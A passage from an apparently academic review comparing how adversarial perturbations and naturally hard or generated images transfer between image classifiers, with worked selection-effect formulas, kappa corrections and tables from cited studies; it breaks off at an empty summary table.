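Liu and colleagues saw no such family effect. Photographs perturbed on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 83% of the time, and those perturbed on ResNet-152 fooled it 82%. The two studies used different attacks, budgets and ResNet versions, any of which could explain the different results. Perturbations made on VGG transferred well in both studies.

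Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, found the same with two VGGs and three members of the Inception family. They used nearly 500 photographs that all five networks labelled correctly with at least 98% confidence. They ran each attack at full strength and then clipped the result to a series of budgets. For one-step attacks made on the average of the two VGGs, the mean untargeted rate was 49% at a budget of 10/255, 63% at 20/255, 77% at 40/255 and 90% at 70/255. These means include the source networks. If they cover all five networks, the two VGGs alone could account for 40 of the 49 points at 10/255, leaving little for the Inception networks.

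Vision transformers differ more from any of these networks than the networks do from one another. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2021 study by Mahmood and colleagues found strong transfer of perturbations within an architectural family but weak transfer between convolutional networks and transformers, in either direction. By contrast, the photographs in ImageNet-A, which were selected with a ResNet-50, still fool the transformer DeiT-base 72% of the time. A fair test of transfer to multimodal language models must also separate out targets that share the source model's image encoder, as LLaVA does when the source is CLIP.

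### Why more steps can mean less transfer

Su and colleagues found that in untargeted transfer, attacks that were stronger on the source model tended to transfer less well. The one-step method transferred best, followed by its iterated version, and then by two attacks that look for the smallest change that will fool the source. Within the iterated attack, fewer steps gave better transfer. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), which applied adversarial training to ImageNet, had already reported that types of perturbation differ in how they transfer.

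The size of the perturbation may explain part of this. An iterated attack can reverse direction on a pixel, so it often changes the picture less overall than a one-step attack with the same budget. Liu and colleagues controlled for this by comparing a one-step attack with their iterated one at the same root-mean-square change of about 23/255. Averaged over all 20 pairs of source and target models, the untargeted attacks fooled the target about 82% of the time with one step and 80% with many. At equal size, the extra steps made the attack more reliable on the source model but not on the others.

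Hsain and colleagues report a clear example from CIFAR-10, with VGG-16 as the source and AlexNet as the target. PGD reduced VGG-16's accuracy from 98% to about 1%, and the one-step method reduced it only to about 18%. On AlexNet the order reversed: accuracy fell from 90% to about 83% under PGD and to about 77% under the one-step method. (They list these figures beside results for a budget of 4/255.)

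The usual explanation is that an iterated attack overfits its perturbation to one network, much as a network can overfit its training images. The first step follows the slope of the loss at the original picture, which other networks partly share. Later steps follow the slope at nearby points, where they can exploit small irregularities in the loss that are specific to that network.

Liu and colleagues shifted a photograph of an anemone fish along two directions, one following VGG-16's gradient and one random, and recorded which of five networks still labelled each version correctly. The regions of correct labels had similar outlines for all five networks, so a large enough shift took the photograph out of every region at about the same point. But VGG-16's region also contained a small pocket of wrong labels that the other four lacked, and a perturbation that lands there fools VGG-16 but not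 the others. This result covers only one two-dimensional slice around one photograph, but it fits the poor transfer of very small perturbations.

Liu and colleagues also compared the gradients directly. Goodfellow and colleagues had explained transfer by networks that learn similar weights, which would make their gradients point the same way. On ImageNet, the cosine of the angle between two networks' gradients turned out to be close to 0, so the gradients were almost at right angles. Transfer is still possible in that case. For a small perturbation δ, the change in the target's loss L_B is roughly

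$$L_B(x+\delta)-L_B(x)\approx\|\nabla_x L_B(x)\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2\cos\phi$$

where φ is the angle between the perturbation and the target's gradient. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and in a space of that many dimensions two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.003. A cosine of 0.05 would look like a right angle on any plot, but a perturbation at that angle would raise the target's loss almost 20 times as much as typical random noise of the same length. A longer perturbation also makes up for a poor angle, which is one reason why the rates climb so steeply with size.

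The same approximation suggests why averaging over models helps. Suppose the gradients of all models have equal length and every pair has the same small cosine c. The average of k of them then has the following cosine with the gradient of a new model:

$$\frac{kc}{\sqrt{k+k(k-1)c}}\approx c\sqrt{k}$$

With four source models, the cosine roughly doubles, because the parts of the gradients peculiar to one model tend to cancel while the shared part remains. Real networks follow this pattern less consistently. Liu and colleagues' gains came from the iterated attack, and a one-step targeted attack did no better when crafted against four networks than against one. Petrov and Hospedales found that averaging three Inception networks helped their one-step attack but not their iterated one. In their third attack, which looks for a small change that fools the source with high confidence, perturbations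 from the averaged sources transferred worst.

Varying the picture works in a similar way. Gu and colleagues review attacks that compute the gradient on randomly resized or shifted copies of the picture, so that the perturbation cannot depend on one exact arrangement of pixels. They report that the first such attack transferred much better, with a much smaller drop in success on the source model.

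### Sources and targets with less in common

Nearly all the source networks so far were trained on the same photographs as their targets. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) used a source trained on chest X-rays. It trained a separate network to perturb X-rays so that they fool this source, then used that network to perturb ImageNet's validation photographs. The rates below are the percentages of photographs whose predicted label changed, with rates for Gaussian noise under the same budget in brackets.

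| Budget | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10/255 | 40.8 (23.6) | 22.0 (18.1) | 20.5 (17.1) |
| 16/255 | 62.1 (33.8) | 34.5 (25.8) | 31.8 (23.3) |
| 32/255 | 88.1 (61.1) | 62.2 (47.2) | 59.5 (39.9) |

Perturbations learned from X-rays transfer to photographs, but at the smallest budget they beat noise by only about 4 points, except on VGG-19. Perturbations learned on comics against the same X-ray model did better, changing ResNet-50's label on 33.7% of photographs at 10/255. So transfer depends on the images used to make the perturbation as well as on the source model. X-ray networks are often initialized with parameters trained on ImageNet, so the source and target models may also be more alike than their subjects suggest.

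In January 2026, Hsain and colleagues tested targets whose design had even less in common with the source's. The source was VGG-16, trained on CIFAR-10, and the targets were classifiers whose only input was a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG). HOG is a hand-designed summary that divides a picture into cells and records how strong the edges in each direction are within each cell. (These "gradients" are changes in brightness across the picture, not gradients of a loss.) A summary this coarse might filter out an adversarial perturbation.

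Hsain and colleagues trained four standard classifiers on the summaries. Two were support vector machines, which look for the boundary that separates classes by the widest margin. The linear one draws flat boundaries, and the kernel one can draw curved ones. They also varied the HOG settings, and the figures here are percentage accuracies for their baseline settings.

| Classifier | Clean, unseen | Clean, seen in training | One step, 4/255 | PGD, 4/255 | One step, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
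|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 26.9 | 54.3 | 30.4 | 37.0 | 13.9 | 25.9 |
| Decision tree | 23.4 | 35.2 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 14.9 | 20.0 |
| Linear support vector machine | 41.3 | 42.0 | 27.4 | 32.5 | 17.7 | 27.2 |
| Kernel support vector machine | 33.4 | 74.3 | 31.0 | 43.2 | 13.2 | 25.8 |

The one-step method hurt classification more than PGD did in all 32 combinations of eight HOG settings and four classifiers. Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD exploits high-level features of VGG-16 that HOG does not preserve, while a single step disturbs the edges that HOG records. The one-step perturbations may also have been larger in total, since the comparison fixed the perturbation budget but not the root-mean-square change.

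Hsain and colleagues conclude that hand-designed features offer no protection, and measure the damage as the drop from each classifier's accuracy on clean pictures. But the classifiers had trained on those pictures, and two had largely memorised them. The nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy falls from 54.3% on the clean pictures to 30.4% when they are perturbed at 4/255, which is still higher than its 26.9% on clean pictures outside its training set. The drop may occur only because the perturbed pictures no longer match their stored copies.

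The linear support vector machine gives better evidence because it scores almost the same on seen and unseen pictures. A perturbation of 4/255 still lowers its accuracy from 42.0% to 27.4%. At 8/255, a one-step perturbation takes all four classifiers well below their accuracy on unseen pictures, which memorisation cannot explain. Random noise of the same size might cause some of this drop, since it also disturbs edges, but Hsain and colleagues did not test it.

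## Can the two transfer rates be compared fairly?

The claim that hard photographs transfer better than perturbations comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, who created ImageNet-A. In the 2019 version of their paper, they wrote that their photographs transfer to unseen classifiers just as perturbations do, and that models' errors on them are consistent enough that an attacker doesn't need to compute gradients. In the 2021 version, they went further and wrote that most perturbations transfer only within a model family, whereas the photographs in ImageNet-A fool every family they tested.

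Hendrycks and colleagues made their own measurements of failure rates on photographs but relied on Su and colleagues for perturbations. Su and colleagues used a very large budget to get their near-100% rates within a family, and their VGG perturbations transferred easily to other families. Gu and colleagues also report that perturbations tend to transfer less well across a wider variety of architectures, so the claim about families has some other support. But the two sets of rates come from different models, photographs and standards of success, and several of these differences could produce a gap on their own.

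### What the comparison leaves uncontrolled

The experimenter chooses a setting that affects each rate, which is the budget for changing the image in the case of perturbations and the strictness of the filter in the case of photographs. Liu and colleagues' rates rose from about 8% to about 80% as the typical change grew from one or two intensity levels to 23. Hendrycks and colleagues liken their filter to an attack, since it picks hard photographs from a pool much as an attack picks a hard perturbation from the allowed set. But nobody can say what budget is as severe as a rule that rejects a photograph if any one of twenty predictions is right. Comparing a strict filter with a small budget will favour photographs, and the opposite pairing will favour perturbations.

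The standard for fooling a classifier also differs. ImageNet-A's 200 classes are distinct enough that any confusion between them is a gross error. Perturbation tests on ImageNet usually keep all 1,000 classes, so a perturbation can succeed more easily, for example by making the target classifier mistake one breed of terrier for another.

The target's ordinary error rate also affects the comparison. A target that errs on 30% of all photographs would err on about 30% of those that fool the source even if the two models had nothing in common. Perturbation experiments often avoid this problem by starting from photographs that every model labels correctly, but that rule would make the transfer rate of hard photographs zero by definition. A larger target may lower the transfer rate for hard photographs while raising it for perturbations. Larger networks generally do better on ImageNet-A, but *The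 Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that transferred attacks on convolutional networks are more likely to succeed when the target is larger or more complex.

Hendrycks and colleagues also picked their photographs by hand, which nobody does for perturbations. This lowers the transfer rate in one respect, because it removes mislabelled photographs, which "fool" every good model. For example, a goose labelled "drake" would transfer almost perfectly, but a careful person would throw it out. Any other effects of hand-picking on the rate are hard to guess.

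Finally, a hard photograph has no clean original on which to test the target, so the closest baseline is the target's error rate on the whole pool the photograph came from. Hendrycks and colleagues instead compare with ImageNet's own test photographs, and DenseNet-121's accuracy is about 90 percentage points lower on ImageNet-A than on those. Some of that drop may not come from filtering, because unfiltered pictures from iNaturalist and Flickr may already be harder than ImageNet's.

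### How selection raises the rate for photographs

Even if an experimenter fixed all of this, searching for photographs that fool one model would still turn up photographs that fool others. Suppose that each photograph has a difficulty p, the probability that a model gets it wrong, and that models fail independently of one another once p is fixed. The source then fails on a share E[p] of the pool, where E stands for the average over all photographs. Source and target both fail on a share E[p²], so the transfer rate is

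$$T=\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]}=\mathbb{E}[p]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mathbb{E}[p]}$$

The first term on the right is the ordinary error rate, which T would equal if all photographs were equally hard. The second term grows with the variance of p, a measure of how widely difficulty varies.

In an invented pool of 10,000 photographs, 9,000 are easy (p = 0.05) and 1,000 are hard (p = 0.9). The source fails on about 450 easy photographs and 900 hard ones, or 13.5% of the pool. Hard photographs therefore make up two thirds of its failures but a tenth of the pool. The target fails on 5% of those 450 and 90% of those 900, or about 832 of the 1,350, so the transfer rate is 62%. That is more than four times the target's error rate on the whole pool, even though the two models share nothing except the photographs.

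A stricter filter raises the rate again. If the experimenter keeps only photographs that fool two source models, the rate for a third is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^3]}{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}=\frac{0.0730}{0.0833}\approx 88\%$$

which is nearly the 90% failure rate on the hard photographs themselves. The make-up of the pool matters as well. If only 1% of the photographs are hard, the rate drops from 62% to 18% with one source model, but only from 88% to 70% with two.

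ImageNet-A's filter is stricter than either of these because it requires twenty wrong predictions. If p took every value from 0 to 1 equally often, two independent failures would give a transfer rate of 75% and twenty would give 95%. Predictions on crops of one photograph by one network are far from independent, so the real filter would give a rate somewhere between the two. This estimate leaves out the filter's cap on the probability of the correct class.

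The independence assumption requires less than it seems to. If the source and target are drawn at random from a large collection of models, and p is the share of the collection that gets the photograph wrong, the formula holds exactly. It holds whether p is high because the object is half hidden or because all the models learned the same mistake from the same training data. Selection therefore does not make the transfer any less real. But a high rate shows only that some photographs in the pool are much harder for models than others, not why they are harder.

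Perturbations involve much less selection of this kind, because an attacker can make almost any picture fool the source. Let q be the probability that the target fails on the perturbed version of a given picture. If the source fails on every perturbed picture, the transfer rate is the average, E[q]. This average weights every picture equally, however hard it is, whereas the formula for photographs weights each one in proportion to p.

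Adversarial experiments also involve some selection, though less. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports the effect named in its title and separates fragile pictures from those that are hard to attack. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023) found that the difficulty of transfer varies greatly between pictures, and that the same pictures stay difficult whatever the attack. An experimenter's choice of starting pictures can therefore shift E[q]. Petrov and Hospedales, for instance, probably lowered their rates by starting only from confidently labelled photographs, since confident predictions are usually harder to overturn. Filtration, by contrast, raises the rate for photographs.

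### Correcting for chance agreement

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted a standard correction for this kind of comparison. Two accurate models will agree on most pictures simply because both are usually right, so the useful quantity is how far their agreement exceeds that. Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to measure how well two people's judgements match, is

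$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

Here c_obs is the share of pictures on which the models are both right or both wrong, and a₁ and a₂ are their accuracies. The expected share, c_exp, is what two models with those accuracies would reach if their errors were independent. Kappa is 0 when the errors overlap as much as chance predicts and 1 when the models fail on exactly the same pictures. It does not depend on which wrong label each model gives.

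In the invented pool of 90% easy and 10% hard photographs, both models are 86.5% accurate, so c_exp is 0.766. They are both wrong on 8.3% of the pool and both right on 81.3%, so c_obs is 0.897 and kappa is 0.56. When the two models have the same error rate e, kappa and the transfer rate are linked by

$$T=e+(1-e)\,\kappa$$

which gives 62% again. Of those 62 points, 13.5 are the target's ordinary error rate and the rest reflect overlap beyond chance.

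Kappa removes the agreement that comes from accuracy alone, but not the agreement that comes from some photographs being harder than others. The two invented models erred independently at any given difficulty, yet their kappa is well above 0. Experimenters also need the whole pool to calculate kappa. On a set where the source fails every time, c_obs and c_exp both equal the target's error rate, so kappa is 0 however often the target fails. ImageNet-A is such a set for the networks used to filter it, and so is a batch of perturbed pictures that all fool their source.

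Geirhos and colleagues applied kappa to silhouettes, line drawings and pictures whose texture had been swapped for that of another object. On all three, convolutional networks agreed with one another more than people did with one another. Kappa between networks and people was close to 0 on the line drawings and the swapped textures, so on those pictures, at least, networks and people mostly had difficulty with different images. These pictures were heavily altered, however, and the results may differ for ordinary photographs.

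### How the ResNet-50 filter distorts the scores

The invented pool treats all models as equally good, but real targets differ. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models and plotted each one's accuracy on ImageNet-A against its accuracy on ordinary photographs from the same 200 classes. The curve bends sharply at ResNet-50's accuracy. Less accurate models score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on the ordinary photographs comes with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A.

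Unfiltered test sets show no such bend. ImageNetV2, for example, is a new set of photographs collected using ImageNet's original method. Models lose less accuracy on it at first, but the loss shrinks slowly as models improve.

A simple model reproduces the knee. Suppose that one ranking of photographs, from easiest to hardest, held for every network, and that a better network simply got further up it. A filter that keeps ResNet-50's failures would then keep everything above ResNet-50's place in the ranking. Every weaker network would fail on all of it, and a stronger one would fail only on the top part. If ResNet-50 erred on 11% of the pool and the target on 10%, the transfer rate would be 10/11, or 91%. One point of ordinary accuracy would have cut the transfer rate by 9 points, close to the slope that Taori and colleagues found. (The 11% is roughly the error rate of a similar network on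 ordinary photographs from these classes. The pool behind ImageNet-A was different, so the match may owe something to luck.)

On a filtered set, then, the transfer rate depends heavily on whether the target is better or worse than the source. Taori and colleagues cite SWAG, a language test of common sense that its makers also filtered against existing models, as further evidence that filtering can produce tests that are hard only for one existing class of models. When SWAG appeared, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, a new model called BERT scored 86%.

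Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argued that a network could not do well on ImageNet-A merely by making different errors from ResNet-50's, because some of the photographs show fog, poor focus or plants in front of the object, which trouble classifiers in general. This is plausible for those photographs, which they describe as a small but sizeable share of the set.

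### Photographs that nearly every model gets right or wrong

The formula for T depends on how widely difficulty varies, and difficulty varies a great deal on ImageNet. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) trained 13 versions of ResNet-18, changing, for example, the architecture, optimiser, learning rate, random start and data order, and recorded which of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs each version got right.

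All 13 networks were right on 48.2% of the photographs, which Meding and colleagues call "trivial", and all 13 were wrong on 14.3%, which they call "impossible". The networks' average accuracy was 69%. If they had erred independently on equally hard photographs, all 13 would have been right on about 0.8% of them and all 13 wrong on about one in four million. Nearly half of an average network's errors (14.3 out of 31 percentage points) fall on photographs that the other 12 networks also get wrong.

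They then compared 11 models chosen to be as different as possible. The models included a vision transformer, CLIP, the very small SqueezeNet, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and a network that uses only small patches of the picture. When one model was allowed to differ from the rest, 46.0% of the photographs were trivial and 11.5% were impossible.

Meding and colleagues also calculated kappa between the ResNet-18 versions, and it was about 0.7 whatever they had changed. A new architecture made hardly more difference than random variation in the hardware. With an error rate of 31%, a kappa of 0.7 corresponds to a transfer rate of about 79% for ordinary errors, without any adversarial filtration. A strict filter would raise the rate further, because it would leave mainly the impossible photographs.

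Some of these errors come from the dataset. Meding and colleagues cite an estimate that about 6% of the validation photographs have a wrong label, and many others show several objects. They found that label errors add to the impossible group but do not explain it. In one experiment, people who saw a trivial and an impossible photograph side by side correctly guessed which was easier for a network 81% of the time. In another, people rated how oddly each photograph presented its objects, and the networks' average accuracy was 61% on photographs rated normal and 34% on those rated very odd. People can therefore see much of the difficulty the networks share, though Meding and colleagues stress that no single factor accounts for it.

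When Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible photographs, kappa fell sharply, in many cases almost to 0. They conclude that the networks had learned different decision boundaries, which the extreme photographs had hidden. But they used the same networks' answers to choose which photographs to remove. As they point out, two networks could still have agreed on the photographs that were left, but removing the ones on which all the networks agreed was bound to lower agreement somewhat.

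### A matched experiment

A fair comparison would start from one pool of photographs that no model has trained on. People would check the labels before any model saw the pictures, so that the models' errors could not affect the curation. The models would come from several families but have similar ordinary accuracy, to avoid the effect of the knee, and each design would be trained at least twice from different random starts. Every model would serve as both source and target, and all would choose from the same list of labels.

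For each pair, the hard photographs would be those in the pool that the source gets wrong. For perturbations, the experimenter would take photographs that both models get right, attack them on the source at several budgets, and also add random noise of the same size. Both results could then go on one scale:

$$S=\frac{T-b}{1-b}$$

The baseline b is the target's error rate, measured on the whole pool for photographs and under the noise for perturbations. For photographs, S equals kappa when the two models are equally accurate. If models err on about 13.5% of the pool, 10,000 photographs would include about 1,350 hard ones per source, enough to measure a rate near 60% with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

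Such an experiment can test the 2021 claim about families, because that claim concerns how much each transfer rate falls when the target's design changes. The experimenter would compare the fall for photographs with the fall for perturbations at several budgets and levels of filter strictness. The experiment cannot settle which kind of image transfers better overall, because it cannot determine what filter strictness is equivalent to a budget of 8/255.

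No published study seems to have done all of this, though the literature on transfer is large and one may exist. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) comes close. It tested vision transformers and ResNets on ImageNet-A and on adversarial perturbations of 1,000 validation photographs. The transformers failed on the same hard photographs as the ResNets. The ResNets were more robust than the transformers to the one-step attack, but not to PGD. However, the hard photographs and the perturbations come from different source models, and according to the paper, a ResNet-50 filter may have made the photographs harder for ResNets in particular.

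Two separate studies have each done about half of the matched experiment. Meding and colleagues tested photographs. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) tested perturbations in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*. They took 69 ImageNet models with accuracies between 79% and 83%, ran 50 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255 on 5,000 validation photographs, and counted only photographs that both models in a pair had labelled correctly. They also trained many versions of two designs, ResNet-50 and the small vision transformer ViT-S. They report the natural logarithm of the percentage fooled, averaged over both directions of transfer, so the percentages below are converted back from those logarithms.

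| What differs between source and target | ResNet-50 (%) | ViT-S (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | 69 | 67 |
| Optimiser settings | 57 | 68 |
| Training method, such as data augmentation or self-supervision | 26 | 31 |
| Architecture (average over the 69 models) | 15 | 15 |

(The last row is a single average that covers all the architectures. Because these are averages of logarithms, the ordinary averages would be somewhat higher.)

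When two models differ only in their random initialization, perturbations transfer about 69% of the time between ResNet-50s, and S for ordinary photographs is about 0.7 between ResNet-18s. When the architectures differ, the transfer rate for perturbations falls to about 15%, while S for photographs barely changes. The 2021 claim predicts this pattern, and these photographs had not been filtered with a ResNet-50.

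The two transfer rates can be compared only roughly. Meding and colleagues' controlled runs centered on convolutional networks, while Hwang and colleagues also averaged over transformers and other designs, which would make the transfer rate for perturbations fall further. Hwang and colleagues measured no noise baseline, and they had to resize some perturbed pictures to fit the target models, which may have weakened the perturbations. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* found only general trends between similarity and transfer, and these varied with the architecture and the attack.

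Hwang and colleagues found that the two kinds of transfer are related. Among their 69 models, pairs of models between which adversarial perturbations transfer well also tend to misclassify the same unperturbed photographs.

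## Does transfer depend on the image being natural, or on how it was found?

People find hard photographs by searching, but make perturbed pictures by following gradients. Hard photographs also often show an object at an odd angle or against an odd background, rather than an ordinary scene under a faint pattern. Either difference could make hard photographs transfer better. Computer graphics and image generators help separate their effects, because an experimenter can change what a picture shows and then search for failures with or without gradients.

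### Familiar objects in strange poses

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) changed only an object's position and orientation. They bought about 100 detailed 3D models and kept the best 30, of which 20 were vehicles and the rest were objects such as traffic lights and park benches. They rendered each one against a plain background. The source classifier, Inception-v3, correctly labelled 83% of the objects' ordinary views.

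Alcorn and colleagues chose each object's pose at random, using three numbers for position and three for rotation, and required only that the object's centre stay in the frame. For the median object, Inception-v3 labelled 3.09% of the poses correctly. When it labelled a pose correctly, tilting the object by about 8 degrees was typically enough to cause an error.

Alcorn and colleagues tested transfer on 1,350 poses of each object that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with at least 90% confidence. The median failure rate across objects was 99.9% for AlexNet and 99.4% for ResNet-50, which are among the highest transfer rates anyone has reported. However, they also report that AlexNet fails on 99.67% of random poses, so selecting poses with Inception-v3 raised AlexNet's failure rate by only about 0.2 points.

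They also tested YOLOv3, a detector trained on MSCOCO, on the 13 objects that have a suitable MSCOCO label. It failed on 75.5% of the poses that had fooled Inception-v3, but on only 19% of those that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly with high confidence. The two models therefore succeed on many of the same poses, although they were trained for different tasks on different photographs. Here too, choosing poses that had fooled Inception-v3 probably raised the failure rate only slightly. If Inception-v3's confident errors are typical of all its errors, YOLOv3 would fail on about 74% of random poses (0.97 × 75.5% + 0.03 × 19%).

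Alcorn and colleagues write that people can recognise many of the misclassified renders. But some of the poses must be hard for anyone, because the object may be tiny or so close that the frame cuts it off, and they call labelling an arbitrary pose "ill-posed". To check the renders against real images, they took 150 photographs that Inception-v3 had misclassified and rendered each object in a matching pose. The network misclassified 98.3% of the renders matched to photographs that looked unlike ImageNet's. It misclassified only about 55% of those matched to photographs that looked like ordinary ImageNet pictures, so something other than the pose probably caused many of the errors on those photographs.

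In a separate experiment, they optimised the pose. They estimated the gradient by changing each pose parameter slightly and re-rendering the object, then used it to adjust the pose until the classifier predicted a chosen wrong label. This succeeded in 92% of attempts, compared with 78% for random search. They tested transfer only on the randomly found poses, so their results do not show whether optimised poses transfer as well.

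### Generated images that several models get wrong

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, usually guided by a text prompt. For *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion, to make pictures of 113 kinds of object. Their prompts combined each object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, as in "A backpack in the wheat field".

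A large CLIP model labelled about 94% of these pictures correctly, so Zhang and colleagues kept only those that fooled four source models (three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50). Graduate students checked the result, and then workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether they could recognise the named object and whether the thing shown could be used as that object. The workers' agreement was 91%. Saying yes or no to a name is easier than choosing one from a long list, so this check is more lenient than the test the classifiers faced. The finished set has 4,835 pictures.

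Seventeen ordinary classifiers, both convolutional networks and vision transformers, failed on 86% to 93% of these pictures. Three versions of CLIP that were not used in the filtering failed on about 78%. As the selection effect predicts, the target models failed more often each time Zhang and colleagues increased the number of source models, from one up to eight, though the failure rate rose more slowly after four.

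The ordinary classifiers may also have trouble with generated pictures in general. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 further on generated pictures that the source models had labelled correctly, and its accuracy on ImageNet-D rose from 8.6% to 27.9%. The same number of extra ImageNet photographs raised it only to 10.4%. So some of the original failures came from unfamiliarity with generated pictures or with objects in such odd settings.

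Zhang and colleagues also applied the four-model filter to real ImageNet photographs. This nearly isolates the effect of naturalness, because the search method is the same for both kinds of picture.

| Target model | Error on ordinary ImageNet (%) | Transfer rate, real photographs (%) | Transfer rate, generated pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 32.1 | 88.9 | 78.1 |
| LLaVA | 20.7 | 58.6 | 50.4 |
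| MiniGPT-4 | 11.2 | 34.8 | 28.0 |

The real photographs transfer better by 7 to 11 points, but this may be because some mislabelled photographs passed the filter, whereas people had checked the labels of the generated pictures. Whether an image is a real photograph therefore seems to matter little when the search is the same.

The rates for LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, both multimodal language models, are not comparable with the CLIP rate because these two models only had to choose between the correct label and the wrong label that a CLIP source model scored highest. Guessing would fail half the time, so LLaVA did no better than chance on the generated pictures.

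### Generated images optimised against one classifier

An image generator also allows an attacker to use a classifier's gradients without adding a pattern to the pixels. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SD-NAE*, did this by altering one word of the prompt. Stable Diffusion represents each word as a token embedding, which is a list of numbers. Starting from a prompt such as "A high-quality image of a cat", they adjusted the numbers for "cat" to solve

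$$\min_{\hat e}\; L\big(F(G(z;\hat e)),\,y\big)+\lambda R(\hat e,e)$$

G is the generator, z is its starting noise, F is the source classifier and y is a wrong label. The word's original embedding is e, and the altered one is ê. The loss L is small when F outputs y. The term R, weighted by λ, penalises moving ê far from e, so that the picture still shows a cat.

Lin and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50. They made 20 attempts for each of ten classes, always starting from a picture that the network labelled correctly, and 43.5% of the 200 attempts succeeded. The successful pictures differ from their starting points in colour, background, viewing angle or style. They judged for themselves whether each picture still showed the right object, and they didn't test the pictures on any other classifier. A follow-up, *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation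 with Momentum* (2024), reports a misclassification rate of 79%, but that also measures success rather than transfer. Optimising content doesn't require gradients. *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images* (2024) presents a genetic algorithm that repeatedly varies the words of a prompt and keeps the wordings whose pictures mislead the classifier.

Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, did measure transfer, and compared generated images with perturbations on the same source and target models. Their method pushes the picture towards a wrong label along the source classifier's gradient while it is forming. It also uses the prompt to mix in content from the wrong class. At each step, the prompt pulls the picture in the direction

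$$\omega(1-\mu)\,v_{\text{right}}+\rho\mu\,v_{\text{both}}$$

where v_right points towards pictures of the right class and v_both towards pictures that fit a prompt naming both classes. The weights ω and ρ set the strength of each pull, and μ sets how much content from the wrong class enters.

The table shows results with ResNet-50 as the source. The averages cover the eight other classifiers (four convolutional networks and four transformers) and include every image, even those that failed to fool the source.

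| Attack | What it changes | Source fooled (%) | Other models fooled, average (%) | Range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean photographs) | nothing | 5.3 | 5.7 | 2.9–10.9 |
| PGD | faint pixel pattern | 99.4 | 7.3 | 4.4–11.8 |
| AutoAttack | faint pixel pattern | 100 | 8.2 | 3.9–13.3 |
| NCF | colours of a photograph | 74.8 | 30.0 | 17.2–37.3 |
| DiffAttack | generator's code for a photograph | 92.5 | 41.6 | 28.4–52.5 |
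| ACA | content of a photograph | 78.8 | 49.6 | 41.8–53.3 |
| NatADiff, random wrong label | whole new picture | 96.9 | 51.8 | 36.8–60.1 |
| NatADiff, similar wrong label | whole new picture | 99.3 | 64.3 | 45.3–72.1 |

DiffAttack finds the internal code from which a diffusion model would produce a given photograph, adjusts that code along the classifier's gradient, and decodes the result into an image. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) calls it the first attack to use a diffusion model.

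PGD and AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, fooled the ResNet-50 almost every time but raised the other models' error by less than 3 points on average. The attacks that visibly change a picture transferred far better from the same source. NatADiff's pictures also transferred fairly well between model families. With a random wrong label, they fooled the convolutional targets 57.7% of the time on average and the transformers 45.9%.

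This comparison favours the visible changes in some ways. Collins and colleagues ran every attack at its default settings and included no perturbation designed to transfer. Hwang and colleagues found about 15% transfer between architectures with PGD, twice the rate in this comparison. The visible changes are also much larger than the perturbations, and larger perturbations transfer better. A recolouring chosen at random might fool many of the models, as random noise does when it is strong enough.

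NatADiff's pictures also lack a suitable baseline, because they are compared with clean photographs and the models may err more on any generated picture. When Lin and colleagues prepared their experiment, ResNet-50 correctly labelled at least 90% of the generated pictures for only 25 of 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes.

Another attack that Collins and colleagues tested gives a rough idea of this baseline. It adds the classifier's gradient to the generation process but no content from the wrong class, and they observe that the resulting change is little more than a faint perturbation. With random wrong labels, these pictures still fooled the other models 31.4% of the time. Faint perturbations hardly transferred in the same tests, so most of that 31.4% is probably error on generated pictures in general. If all of it is, then S, the score for transfer beyond the baseline, is about 30% for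 NatADiff with random wrong labels.

Varying μ gives the clearest sign that content matters. As Collins and colleagues raised it from 0 to 0.2 to 0.5, the average rate on the other models rose from 46.7% to 51.8% to 65.9%, while the rate on the source barely moved (95.2%, 96.9% and 98.5%). But at high values some pictures showed both objects, or only the wrong one, and a model that assigns the wrong class to such a picture has not really been fooled. They chose 0.2 because they found no such pictures at that setting when they looked through the results. Choosing a wrong label similar to the true one carries a related risk, because a generated terrier may look more like the other breed. The rates for random labels are therefore safer evidence.

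### Search method against type of change

The table below arranges the measured transfer rates by how the experimenters searched and what they changed. A dash means that none of these studies reports a rate for that combination.

| Search method | Faint pixel pattern | Visible edit of a photograph | Different picture |
|---|---|---|---|
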